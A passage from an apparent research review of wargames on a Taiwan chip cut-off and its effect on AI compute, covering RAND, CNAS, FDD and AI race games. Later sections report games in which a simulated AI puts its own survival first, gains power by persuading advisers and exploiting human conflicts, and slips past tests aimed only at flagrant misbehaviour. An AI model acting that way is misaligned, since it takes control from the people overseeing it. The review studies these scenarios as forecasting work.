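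Martin and colleagues also found through the exercise that official planning scenarios for a conflict over Taiwan did not include the loss of its chip capacity as a likely consequence. The CSIS invasion game does not include it either.

### CNAS's four-year contest

In an online CNAS exercise in April 2021, 30 people from government, industry and civil society formed American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams to explore how China might gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without starting a war. The game opened with a two-month production halt caused by corrupted code at three TSMC fabs. Nobody could tell whether a software fault or a cyberattack was responsible.

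The teams then made four moves, each covering a year, from 2025 to 2029. According to CNAS, they had to name a target and an intended effect for every action. The Chinese team could, for example, order a cyberattack on the air filters of a TSMC fab to stop production of 2-nanometre chips. The organisers worked out the results with rules built around five measures: public sentiment, each country's level of technology, the financial health of companies, chip output and chip demand. They also added random events between moves.

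The Chinese team relied mostly on money, according to Zafar's account of the full study in *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. The team offered access to Chinese markets, subsidised joint research, recruited foreign experts and bought stakes in TSMC and ASML. It also kept up restrictions on Taiwanese farm exports and tourism, and sometimes used its military to distract the other teams from its long-term strategy.

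The Taiwanese team tried to make both the United States and China more dependent on TSMC, hoping to give each a reason to leave the island alone or protect it. This frustrated the Americans, who wanted TSMC to share technology and build leading-edge fabs abroad. The talks failed and relations suffered. Barnes (2022), in *How the Computer Chip Shortage Could Incite a U.S. Conflict With China*, adds that the American team wanted to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers to the United States, and that the Taiwanese team resisted, fearing it would lose them permanently.

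Becca Wasser, who helped design and lead the game, told Barnes that whatever the Americans tried alone "really fell flat". A summary from CNAS (2022) also concludes that neither Taiwan nor the United States could stop Chinese coercion by itself. However, the organisers had given joint actions a better chance of success than solo ones, so their rules favoured this conclusion. The quarrel over fabs and engineers is stronger evidence, because it arose from what the teams wanted.

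That quarrel also reveals a disagreement between the Taiwanese team and RAND's researchers over whether American dependence on Taiwan's chips makes the island safer. Martin and colleagues argue that moving some production elsewhere would make the United States more willing to defend Taiwan, since it would have less to lose economically. The Taiwanese team treated American dependence as protection, often called the "silicon shield". Martijn Rasser, one of the CNAS researchers, suggested that Taiwan spread its fabs abroad in exchange for stronger security guarantees. Whether that would be a good bargain depends on how far Taiwan could trust the guarantees. Settling the disagreement would require playing the same crisis twice, once with production concentrated in Taiwan and once with it spread out, which neither exercise did.

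TSMC's expansion in Arizona has since gone partly against the Taiwanese team's wishes, though the newest processes still start in Taiwan.

*In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022), from the think tank Global Taiwan Institute, criticised the CNAS study for not explaining how coercion short of war would give China control of the fabs. It noted that Chinese economic pressure on Australia had backfired, and that years of pressure on Taiwan had not brought China-friendly politicians to power in large numbers. This is a fair objection to the idea of a takeover, but it matters less for a shortage, because China does not need to control a fab to stop it from working.

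### Electricity for the fabs

In the summer of 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, tested that possibility in "Energy Siege", an exercise it ran with a research centre at National Chengchi University in Taipei. Its five teams played China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of other partners. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) describes three linked scenarios in which China squeezes Taiwan's gas imports through pressure on suppliers, cyberattacks, rumours and coastguard patrols. The organisers assumed a forceful American intervention in the second scenario and none in the third.

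As gas ran low in the second scenario, Taiwan's government players asked for electricity generation to be cut in half. They protected households and essential services and suspended most industrial use. By the seventh day, they expected the energy company players to be preparing to close export industries, which fits CSIS's finding that gas would last about ten days. Representatives of the chip industry warned about the long-term costs, and other players objected to "sacrificing the engine to keep the lights on".

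The closure of the fabs is more believable in Energy Siege, where the players chose it, than in RAND's scenario, where the organisers had written it in. Energy Siege's players didn't always choose such deep cuts. In its third scenario, the government planned to cut industrial power by at least 5% if its own convoys failed.

The American players, who imitated a Trump-style administration, wanted to keep the fabs running. In the first scenario, they offered Taiwan gas in return for investment in the United States. In the third, their only dedicated energy measure was to prioritize American gas for chip-related manufacturing, which left household needs unprotected. Some participants worried that Washington might strike a private deal with Beijing that kept chips flowing but excluded Taipei. FDD recommends that TSMC consider buying American gas under its own long-term contracts.

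So the fabs might be among the last places in Taiwan to lose power, whereas in RAND's game the organisers had factories stop while basic services continued. The chip cut-off could then be partial, with Taiwanese civilians losing power so that the fabs could keep running. Participants also thought a fall in chip output was the event most likely to trigger wider foreign intervention. That gives Taiwan's government a reason to warn customers about shortages early. The Taiwanese team did so, although some players feared it would damage Taiwan's reputation as a reliable supplier.

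Other recent exercises are less informative about chips. One from CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, found that Europe would mainly contribute industrial and logistical support to an American-led coalition in a war over Taiwan. Experts at a two-day exercise in Taiwan in 2026 called the island's crisis preparations "too romantic", according to *Taiwan warned of widening 'resilience gap' in civil defences* (Chung, 2026). A Taiwanese exercise in 2024 did examine the chip industry, but Digitimes reports that it highlighted customers' efforts to find suppliers elsewhere and pressure to cut carbon emissions.

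Events far from Taiwan can also put the chip supply at risk, as a real crisis showed in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (2026) reports that a war in Iran threatened supplies that chipmakers need and looked likely to raise Taiwan's electricity costs. TSMC and government officials gave reassurances, but investors and industry executives warned that the risk would grow the longer the war lasted.

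### Which supply figures are out of date

RAND and CNAS both put Taiwan's share of chips below 10 nanometres at 92%. RAND took the figure from an industry report of April 2021, before TSMC made any advanced chips in Arizona, so it is no longer reliable for a crisis today. Insurance Journal (2026) says Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, but it probably counts a broader range of chips, so the difference does not prove that Taiwan's share has fallen by a third. For AI processors, about 90% is still a reasonable estimate.

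TSMC has become more dominant in the foundry market while starting to spread out its factories. Martin and colleagues put its market share at 54%, and Insurance Journal now reports 70% of revenue.

The customers have also changed. A table in the RAND study lists personal computers and cars as Nvidia's main markets, which was sensible for an exercise about the whole economy in 2022. A new version would need AI companies on its industry team.

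### What a cut-off would do to AI

Suppose, for illustration, that the world's AI data centres have 100 units of compute and 8 new units arrive each month, 90% of them from Taiwan. In a normal year, the data centres gain 12 × 8 = 96 units and end with 196. If Taiwan's supply stops, only 0.8 units arrive each month, or 9.6 in the year. The original 100 keep running, so the total is 109.6. AI companies would have slightly more compute than when the crisis began, but 44% less than they had expected.

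No precise current count of the world's AI compute exists to replace the 100 units, but the growth rate can be checked against Epoch AI's finding that added capacity doubles every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same pace, it rises by about 8% a month, so 8 units is realistic for the first month. By the twelfth month, however, nearly 19 units would be arriving, and the normal total after a year would be 252 units instead of 196. The table compares steady and growing supply, with different shares for Taiwan.

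| New supply in a normal year | Share lost | Total after a normal year | Total after a year's cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 8 units a month | 90% | 196 | 110 | 44% |
| Steady, 8 units a month | 62% | 196 | 136 | 30% |
| Growing, doubling every nine months | 90% | 252 | 115 | 54% |
| Growing, doubling every nine months | 100% | 252 | 100 | 60% |

The length of the halt matters more than Taiwan's exact share. If supply were otherwise steady, a two-month stop in all Taiwanese production would remove 14.4 units and leave the world with 7% less compute at the end of the year. If replacement took the two to five years that Martin and colleagues estimate, the world's total compute would be 119 units instead of 292 after two years, and 148 instead of 580 after five. In every case AI development slows but does not stop, as players of AI race games have also found.

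TSMC could not easily make up months of lost production. CNAS (2026) reports that companies see TSMC's manufacturing capacity as the main limit on how fast they can add AI compute, and a Broadcom executive said it was already reaching that limit. Recovery also depends on why production stopped. A fab that has only lost power can restart, but a destroyed one would take years to rebuild.

Stockpiles of chips would delay the shortfall. RAND's objection to stockpiling applies less to AI than to phones or watches, because many companies can use the same finished Nvidia processor. But a company that stores processors has less compute in the meantime, and demand is too high for companies to leave many unused. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (2022) describes an American survey in which manufacturers' stocks of key chips had fallen from about 40 days' supply before the pandemic to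 under five. Those manufacturers were not AI companies, but for a sense of scale, 40 days' supply in the example above is about 11 units, and five days' supply is little more than one.

Packaging works in the opposite direction. As long as processors made in Arizona depend on Taiwan for packaging, the last row of the table, which assumes no new supply, may be more accurate for American companies than the 90% rows. Memory makers elsewhere could keep producing, but that would not help without processors. Huawei, which supplies roughly 6% of AI chips through a separate supply chain, would continue producing, so if only a tenth of the world's supply survived, more than half of it could be Chinese.

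The calculation also assumes that every installed chip keeps working. If 5% failed in a year and companies had no spare parts, they would lose 5 units, more than half of the 9.6 that arrive.

Governments would then decide who gets what is left. The industry players in RAND's exercise wanted Washington to ration chips, but the exercise did not settle how Washington would choose between weapons, hospitals, carmakers and AI companies. If the armed forces took half of the new supply in the steady 90% case, everyone else would share 4.8 units. The government's main target might instead be existing data centres. Requisitioning a tenth of them would give it 10 units at once, more than a year of new supply. An AI company could therefore lose compute even if its chip deliveries continued.

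RAND's peaceful scenario could be worse for American AI companies than the contested one, because China takes over the fabs intact and can decide who buys the 86.4 units that nobody gets when the fabs close. It could sell to everyone, as the industry players hoped, or keep the best chips for its own AI companies. China would struggle to use the fabs fully without Western designs and the engineers who had fled, and a production line set up for one advanced chip cannot readily switch to another. But even half of the output would be more than four times what everyone else could get from factories outside Taiwan.

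## What do AI race games show when players can act against Taiwan?

In *Intelligence Rising*, players can respond to a chip shortage by rushing out a model, hacking a rival or dropping safety research, and they can also use force over Taiwan. The RAND and CNAS exercises had no team for an AI company, so none of those first three responses was possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 runs of *Intelligence Rising*, almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. They judged that Taiwan "often comes up but is not determinative". But in around a third of the most recent runs, compute was the main factor in the Chinese team's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and took over TSMC's fabs.

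Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had the idea for the game. In 2017 he took part at Oxford in a three-person role-play about the future of AI, which "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. For its first two years his own version had almost no rules, and players could often choose their roles. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that the supply of AI hardware came up even then, so the players' interest in chips does not come only from the rules added later.

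### How a run works

The four teams are the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Most runs have 8 to 12 players, two or three on each team. Each round simulates two years. A run takes about four hours to play and often simulates ten to fourteen years, according to CSER. That is long enough for a chip shortage to affect AI development, unlike the three or four weeks simulated in the CSIS invasion game.

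The teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once and describes the results. A team has two policy actions per round, which can be anything its players think of, from a new law to a cyberattack or a blockade. At least one must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slides for players.

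Because of the two-action limit, if the American government uses one action to send convoys to Taiwan, it has only one left for everything else in those two years, including anything it wants to do about AI companies. One possible link between a Taiwan crisis and AI policy is therefore that the crisis leaves the president less time for AI.

Teams also assign their AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which technologies a team must develop before others. The tree has two branches, one for language and models of the world, and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. A team that develops a general language model attracts more researchers. It can then build a text-completion product to earn money or an automated propaganda tool to increase its influence.

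The fourth and highest level of the tree is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues its own goals, or a collection of specialised AI services that together can do almost anything.

Each team has separate scores for soft power (influence and persuasion), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. Another score, out of ten, measures global stability. According to the slides, a team wins by leading every other team by three points on one of its own scores for a full round, or by building transformative AI safely. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if someone builds transformative AI without enough safety measures.

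Dice rolls determine whether many actions succeed, and usually whether a finished transformative system is safe. The odds that it is safe depend on how much safety research the teams have done. Even when the players had agreed to slow down and everyone had kept to the agreement, the facilitators typically still needed a roll to decide how the game ended.

These rules give players a reason to build up their armed forces, because a large enough lead in hard power wins the game without any AI breakthrough. They offer no equivalent reward for a settlement that leaves everyone secure.

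### Why a chip shortage slows AI without stopping it

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that disruptions to the chip supply "slow, rather than stop" AI progress and cause instability and mistrust. In a typical example, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, which slows American companies' research. The United States responds in a way that lowers global stability, but the two sides contain the escalation.

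The slowdown is partly a result of how the game represents compute. A team's research capacity is a single score that covers researchers, data and compute. Losing access to new chips lowers the score, but the team keeps its researchers and data, and the facilitator decides how far the score falls.

Suppose an American company has six units of research capacity and rolls one die for each unit, as teams did in the 2020 version. A five or a six is a success, as in the later slides. If a project needs one success, the company has a 91% chance of finishing it in one round (1 − (2/3)⁶). If China then seizes the fabs and the facilitator halves the company's capacity to three dice, the chance falls to 70%. For a project that needs two successes, the same loss cuts the chance from 65% to 26%. The size of the delay therefore depends on choices by the designers and the facilitator.

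The direction of this result is credible because the earlier calculation of a cut-off's effect on AI also showed slower growth rather than a halt. The size of the delay in any run is weaker evidence. One participant asked for a more detailed treatment of compute, and the designers added a separate mechanism for it.

The game also assumed that TSMC's fabs in Arizona would start production in 2026 or 2027. In 2024, the facilitators worried that this was too optimistic and that a real loss of Taiwan would be worse than in their runs. The first Arizona fab met that date, but their worry was still reasonable because the fab depends on Taiwanese packaging.

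### Do the findings on Taiwan fit together?

"Often comes up" and "around a third" are compatible because players can threaten Taiwan, blockade it or send ships without seizing a fab, and can do so for reasons other than compute. The study does not define "most recent". If it means the 15 runs since January 2023, a third is only about five runs.

The claim that Taiwan is "not determinative" is harder to reconcile with the other results. When China seized the fabs, American and other Western AI companies fell back "significantly". In some runs, China also restarted production and increased its own compute. In a close race, a large loss for one side and a gain for the other should sometimes change who wins.

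Timing probably explains much of this. Seizing the fabs reduces the number of chips a rival can buy later but doesn't affect those already in its data centres. A team that learns its rival is about to finish transformative AI needs something that works immediately, such as a cyberattack or an air strike. The study's account of the endgame is therefore more about hacking, theft and attacks on the leader than about chip supply.

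Theft can also cancel out an advantage in chips. Stealing a model or the secrets behind it was one of the most common actions across all the runs, and the leader in AI was often not the leader in cyber power. A Chinese team could catch up without an invasion, and an American team that lost its chip supply could make up some of the loss through theft.

Finally, more than one team often reached transformative AI in the last round. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one system, 64% with two, and 51% with three. Seizing Taiwan's fabs makes a bad ending more likely if it lets China catch up and add another system, but less likely if it keeps an American company from finishing. Control of Taiwan could therefore greatly affect individual runs without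 consistently making endings better or worse.

Most plausibly, Taiwan sometimes affected who was ahead but rarely determined whether a run ended well. This is an inference, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not compare the endings of runs with and without a seizure.

Even on that reading, the stability score is a reason not to treat Taiwan as a side issue. In one example from the study, stability starts at 7 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth round, mostly because of unsolved problems with AI or hostile acts between the United States and China. If a clash over Taiwan lowered the score by two points, it would fall to 5 in the first round, but in the fourth it could reach zero, at which point everyone loses.

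### An invasion with nobody playing Taiwan

The invasions in the study end with China controlling TSMC's plants, but in most of the CSIS runs China failed to conquer Taiwan. In *Intelligence Rising*, an invasion is one policy action among many, and a facilitator decides the result by rolling a few dice instead of using detailed military rules.

That simplicity is reasonable in a game about AI, but it makes seizing the fabs look easier than it probably would be. It also leaves the facilitator to decide what condition the fabs are in, which matters because China can benefit from them only if they survive the fighting and it can keep them running.

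No one plays TSMC either, or the governments of Taiwan and Japan, whose cooperation was essential to a successful defence in the CSIS runs. The facilitator has to imagine how all of them would react while also tracking four teams and a decade of technological change.

The designers defend using so few teams on the grounds that, in early runs, the teams they added with no advanced AI research and no authority over it had little effect on the game. That is a good reason to leave most countries out of a race to AGI. It is less convincing for Taiwan, which could refuse to surrender, disable its fabs or make a deal with either side even though it has no leading AI company.

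### One run, from a clash near Taiwan to a nuclear attack

Gruetzemacher facilitated an online run in which two people played the United States and one each played China, Alphabet and Tencent. The players' later accounts show how a Taiwan crisis and an AI agreement can affect each other.

The Chinese player had played before and began building up cyber power in secret in the first round. The American players spent six years of game time negotiating a treaty to stop most research on more capable AI and concentrate on safety. During the talks, a Chinese show of force near Taiwan escalated. Gruetzemacher announced that the two navies had each sunk one of the other's ships, and that AI negotiations were suspended for the round. The Chinese player then declared that China would stand down, because the treaty required peace. All four teams eventually signed the treaty.

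The clash interrupted the AI talks because the facilitator decided that the ships had sunk and that the talks had to stop. The hope of an AI treaty then helped to end the clash, which is more interesting because a player chose to give up military pressure on Taiwan for the sake of an agreement.

The treaty collapsed for reasons unrelated to Taiwan. It had no independent arbiter and did not bind companies outside the game. China was close to winning the game through its lead in cyber power, so the American players agreed to ignore Alphabet breaking the treaty to develop cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly began work on AGI. China responded by hacking the company's servers and attacking its headquarters in California. This left Alphabet with one unit of research capacity and one die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed.

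The United States then attacked China with nuclear weapons, but China kept its cyber advantage and won. China spent years checking a system of AI services before deploying it, and a final roll of a ten-sided die showed that the system was safe.

When the Chinese player wanted to stop American AI at the last moment, they chose a target in California rather than Taiwan. This fits the explanation that an attack on the chip supply works too slowly to matter in the final stage of the race.

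One American player, who had switched between imitating a real administration and playing an altruist in government, was surprised at how quickly the chance of winning overcame the wish to cooperate, and wanted a version in which everyone could win together. The Chinese player left a ban on hacking out of a revised draft of the treaty, and the Americans, short of time, signed it without noticing. A real foreign ministry would probably have read the draft more carefully, though leaders under pressure do miss things.

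### What happened to safety measures

Most teams secretly used underhand tactics while publicly criticising others for the same behaviour. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important AI safety was, but assigned most of their own researchers to building more powerful systems and turned to safety only near the end.

In "quite a few" runs, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from completing transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from its own country, and it could be either the United States or China. China attacked more often when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety.

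Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw strong safety efforts fail to protect the leader because a state that was behind started a conflict to avoid living under its rival's values. They came away more worried about a war over AI.

Few runs produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply. The facilitator also made cheating harder if the parties had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with considerable research capacity cheated. The private question may have encouraged this, since it reminds every player that cheating is possible. But in the run above, the American players and Alphabet broke the treaty without that prompt.

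Nobody delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every run. Many players already knew about the risks. China's years of checking in the run above look like an exception, but the facilitators may not have counted the checking as a delay, or may not have included that run among the 43. China had defeated its rivals by then, so it could wait without fear that someone else would finish first.

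Players were more willing to stop earlier in the race than at the last step. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before anyone reached transformative AI often prevented a catastrophe, though they say this approach is perhaps less realistic. Stopping at the last step is harder because the team gives up a win within reach, and its rival may take it instead.

Players also have little to lose by gambling at the end of a run. If they deploy an unsafe system, they lose only a game that was about to finish, whereas real executives and officials would have to live with the consequences. The absence of any delays is therefore a warning about competitive pressure, but a poor guide to how often real companies would refuse to wait.

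Military conflict "never improves" the endgame, according to the study. The conflict destroyed data centres, reduced the number of researchers and interrupted safety work. It also gave each side a reason to deploy quickly, before it knew what the other was doing.

This suggests that a chip shortage caused by a Taiwan conflict may not give safety researchers more time. In the game, safety research uses the same capacity as other AI research, so a team that loses compute has less for both. If it also feels threatened, it will probably cut safety first. A real company could protect its safety team's share of the remaining compute, but the players' behaviour gives little reason to expect that.

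The study links only some of these results to Taiwan directly:

| Result | Connection to Taiwan in the study |
|---|---|
| Military force before the endgame | Direct: usually over Taiwan or a naval blockade of China |
| Western AI companies fall back after losing chips | Direct: China seizes the fabs or blocks exports |
| Global stability falls after a chip cut-off | Direct: through the American response |
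| The runner-up attacks the leader | General: the example is a cyberattack on Alphabet |
| Parties cheat on AI agreements | General |
| No team delays deployment over imminent safety concerns | General |
| Military conflict never improves the endgame | General, but it covers fighting over Taiwan |

The study is therefore not evidence that a Taiwan crisis makes companies abandon safety measures. Companies neglected safety in races generally, and the study has no separate result for runs with a Taiwan crisis. A crisis might make the neglect worse, but it might have little effect if companies were already skipping every safety measure they could.

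The facilitators came to believe that good outcomes often require both sides to agree to respect other states' autonomy after transformative AI arrives, so that the side that is behind has less reason to attack. Taiwan complicates such an agreement because China does not accept that the island is a separate state. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list Taiwan's sovereignty among the disputes that could prevent an agreement, and say that nobody knows whether the dangers of AI would make that dispute easier to resolve.

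### How reliable is the study?

Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox designed the game, facilitated the runs and co-wrote the study. They acknowledge that this allowed them to push the stories in particular directions, both deliberately and without noticing. They also discussed their experiences with one another throughout, so their accounts are not independent. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any runs. After the three facilitators had each written down answers separately, he led the session in which they compared what they remembered.

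Facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 runs (40%) and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter. The form covered military actions and threats, so the 17 completed forms could have been used to count these, but the study mostly uses phrases such as "often" and "in quite a few games". People remember nuclear wars more easily than trade negotiations, so dramatic runs may have seemed more common than they were.

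The players were also unusual, since in at least 25 runs more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five runs took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. Unlike most participants in RAND's exercise, such players already know how important Taiwan's fabs are. Politicians might think of seizing TSMC less often, or only after an adviser suggested it.

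Britain hosted 21 runs, the United States 7 and other countries 7, and the remaining 8 were fully online. None took place in mainland China. The players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The finding about compute and Taiwan therefore reflects what mostly Western AI enthusiasts thought China would do. The same caution applies to the finding that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one.

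Instructions to players can also affect how often extreme actions occur. In the early version, Avin and colleagues wanted realistic moves but also some unlikely ones, so as a rule of thumb, one action in ten was to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This helps a group explore unusual futures, but it also makes at least one surprising event very likely in a run with dozens of actions.

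In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, based on newer research into how governments could regulate frontier AI, and the study excludes every run that used it. This keeps the 43 runs comparable, but it removes the runs where governments had the most developed options. The study describes government players as slow to react and lacking imagination, which might not hold under the newer rules. The study also can't show whether better policy options would have made an attack on Taiwan less attractive.

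Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes newer runs of the game with OpenAI or DeepSeek as company teams. This corrects a weakness of the older version, in which smaller AI companies appeared only as outside shocks. The article repeats the study's main findings but gives no new figures on Taiwan. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that he wanted to run the game for members of the Trump administration.

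## Has anyone gamed a Taiwan conflict in a world close to superintelligence?

Hardly anyone has, as far as is publicly known. *Intelligence Rising* lets players attack Taiwan during a race to transformative AI, but the study of the game describes the use of force over Taiwan mainly before the final stage of the race. The main public evidence from games covering the last months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work) is one player's short account of a game run by the AI Futures Project. Taiwan became more valuable during that game, but the player does not report an attack on it.

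Two other exercises cover part of the subject, though neither involved superintelligence. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, held a workshop on three imagined attacks on Taiwan, one of which relies heavily on military AI. CSIS had an AI system play Beijing in a Taiwan crisis.

### How the AI Futures Project's game works

The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, draws on roughly 25 tabletop exercises, according to an online walkthrough of the scenario. Only a few players have published anything about the group's games, so some runs may have included a war over Taiwan that outsiders don't know about.

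In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Adler describes a simulation with about a dozen people at the table. Adler played the AI, others played the US president and chief of staff, and one person played the entire AI safety community. In other runs, players have also represented China, Europe and the leading AI companies.

A dice roll determines the AI's goals. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Another roll might produce an AI that shares people's values, one that does not, or a mixture. The organisers therefore don't decide in advance whether the AI is dangerous, but they do choose the odds, and one roll can shape an entire run.

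Each round of Adler's game took half an hour and covered a few months. The AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so if a team had cut off the chip supply, AI progress would have slowed only if the facilitator changed that pace.

A facilitator from the project guides the story and decides what the players' actions achieve. One participant, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, said a game took over six hours. The participant wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, but the game master only had time to improvise quick rulings. Another reader asked Kokotajlo about the rules, hoping they were ready to publish. Without the rules, outsiders can't tell how the game handles chip production or a blockade.

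### A pause that held and a pause that China could not get

The player who wrote about Taiwan had taken part in two runs. One resembled Plan A, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In that run, an unusually capable American government that was deeply worried about AI led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, so the humans won easily.

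The other run, "Optimal China", gave these qualities to the Chinese government instead. That government would accept neither a global catastrophe caused by AI nor American dominance through AI. The other human players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to. The run began about nine months before superintelligence, and the AIs won easily.

The player explains that China had much less to bargain with. When the United States proposes a pause, it gives up a good chance of winning the race, so China gains from almost any deal that guarantees it a share of the benefits. When China proposes one, a leading American company and a government unconcerned about losing control of AI have little reason to accept. China also had limited influence abroad. In the American-led run, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support its counterproposal because they feared opposing the United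 States.

This explanation is plausible, but each version has only one reported run, and the organisers had decided which government would be worried about AI. That choice partly caused the pause in the American-led run. An American government as worried as the Chinese one might also have accepted Beijing's proposal.

The player does not mention whether China tried to use Taiwan as leverage. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and an organiser later wanted to rerun the scenario with China pushing harder for a deal early on. Threatening to blockade Taiwan's chip exports would be an obvious way to push, since a blockade would endanger the American lead in compute. But the threat might make Washington treat the pause as blackmail and reject it.

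The AIs gained power largely through persuasion. As they became more capable, everyone with influence needed AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. American companies missed the problem because they mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The account does not describe a Taiwan war, which would have given the AIs another conflict to exploit. The player doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the game.

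### Why a pause would depend on Taiwan too

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the proposal, describes how the United States and China could make such a pause work without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Inspectors would have to track each new chip from a small number of factories, including TSMC's, to a licensed customer.

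The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the earlier example of 100 installed units of compute, 1.5 units would remain hidden. Taiwan makes 7.2 of the 8 new units that arrive each month, which is more than 1.5 units a week. If inspectors lost access to the fabs, the uninspected new compute could soon exceed everything that either side had hidden.

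A Taiwan crisis could also end the agreement for political reasons. The essay's example is New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which broke down in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine. The player who described the successful pause does not say whether it had to survive a comparable dispute.

### What happened when missiles destroyed the data centres

At one point in the Optimal China run, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. The player noted that Taiwan, the largest source of new compute, suddenly became even more important, because a month of its production was now larger relative to what remained.

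Suppose the missiles destroy 70 of the 100 installed units. The fabs still make 8 units a month, but these now add about 27% to the surviving 30 units instead of 8% to the original 100. The 70% loss is only an illustration, since the player gives no figure.

| | Before the strikes | After the strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | 100 units | 30 units |
| One month's new chips, compared with installed compute | 8% | 27% |
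| One month's chips from Taiwan alone | 7% | 24% |
| Time Taiwan needs to match installed compute | 14 months | 4 months |

The world could replace the lost 70 units in about nine months with Taiwan's production. Without it, only 0.8 units would arrive each month, so replacement would take more than seven years unless new fabs opened elsewhere.

The conclusion from *Intelligence Rising* that seizing the fabs works too slowly to decide the end of a race assumes that the rival's data centres survive. If they are destroyed, a government that controls Taiwan's output could overtake everyone else within months. It would still need buildings, electricity and cooling for the new chips, and the missiles that destroy data centres may destroy much of that infrastructure too.

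The same calculation gives the other side a stronger reason to destroy the fabs. A country already willing to fire missiles at data centres might soon attack the fabs too, so Taiwan's greater importance could lead to strikes on the island rather than an invasion.

The player added that the same thing could happen without fighting if a far more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip. Existing data centres would lose much of their value, and the factories able to make the new chip would matter more. The player was speculating about the real world, and this did not occur in the run.

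The strikes are the only part that the player reports as an event. Taiwan's new importance is an interpretation, because the player describes no negotiation, blockade or invasion that followed from it. The player also doesn't identify who fired the missiles, whose data centres they hit or how the facilitator worked out the damage. An organiser said that five groups of AI systems controlled about 90% of the world's compute in the game. If that compute was in a few large sites, it would have been easy to destroy quickly.

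Some of the missing information may be confidential. The player cited the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who attended, and so did not name the other players or disclose their own role. As a result, readers can't tell whether the person who thought the AIs had won easily was playing the AIs. But the rule allows organisers to publish the sequence of moves, so they could release a much fuller record without naming any players.

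### Does the game leave out the loss of Taiwan?

One reader of the account thought China would probably take Taiwan, and that the loss would matter in all but the fastest and most abrupt accelerations of AI research. The reader complained that people weren't giving this enough weight, though the complaint may be about AI forecasts generally as much as this game. There is no evidence that the reader played in it.

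The exception for a very fast acceleration makes sense. If the normal compute supply doubles the total every nine months, 100 units become 126 after three months and 200 after nine. If China cut off Taiwan's 90% share of that supply on the first day, the totals would be about 103 and 110, or 19% and 45% less than expected. The shortage would barely affect companies that reached superintelligence within weeks through better software, but it would greatly affect companies that needed the full nine months.

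A war could also start long before the date when the game is set. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that most AI forecasts treat a conflict over Taiwan as a fight about AI, although China might attack for other reasons before either the US or Chinese government takes AGI seriously. Some of the *AI 2027* forecasters now think superintelligence will most likely arrive in the 2030s, which leaves more time for such a war to happen first.

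A two-year halt in Taiwanese production would leave the world with less than half the compute it had expected, so players would start from a very different position. The United States might keep its lead, because China also relies on Taiwanese chips and Washington would probably stop selling chips to China. The two governments might instead settle the conflict by giving China better access to Taiwan's chips, which an American president who did not expect AGI might consider a small concession.

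Leaders might also discover the importance of AGI during the war. The essay predicts that they would respond with secret AI projects and attacks on data centres and fabs, leaving little room for safety research. It describes these ideas as mostly speculation, but a game could easily test them by starting with the fabs closed and the two armed forces already fighting.

### War without Taiwan

Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on the future of animals and other sentient beings, has adapted the AI Futures Project's game. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* describes a run in Warsaw in September 2025, in which 19 leaders of the animal movement played governments, AI companies, farming businesses and campaigners. The session lasted three hours, and its scenario began in January 2029. After the second of four rounds, the organisers announced that American companies had developed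 AGI.

The United States tightened its controls on chip exports. China responded by expanding its own production and signing a deal with the European Union for chip components. A brief agreement to pause AI collapsed, and by the end China was storing food for war while countries formed opposing blocs.

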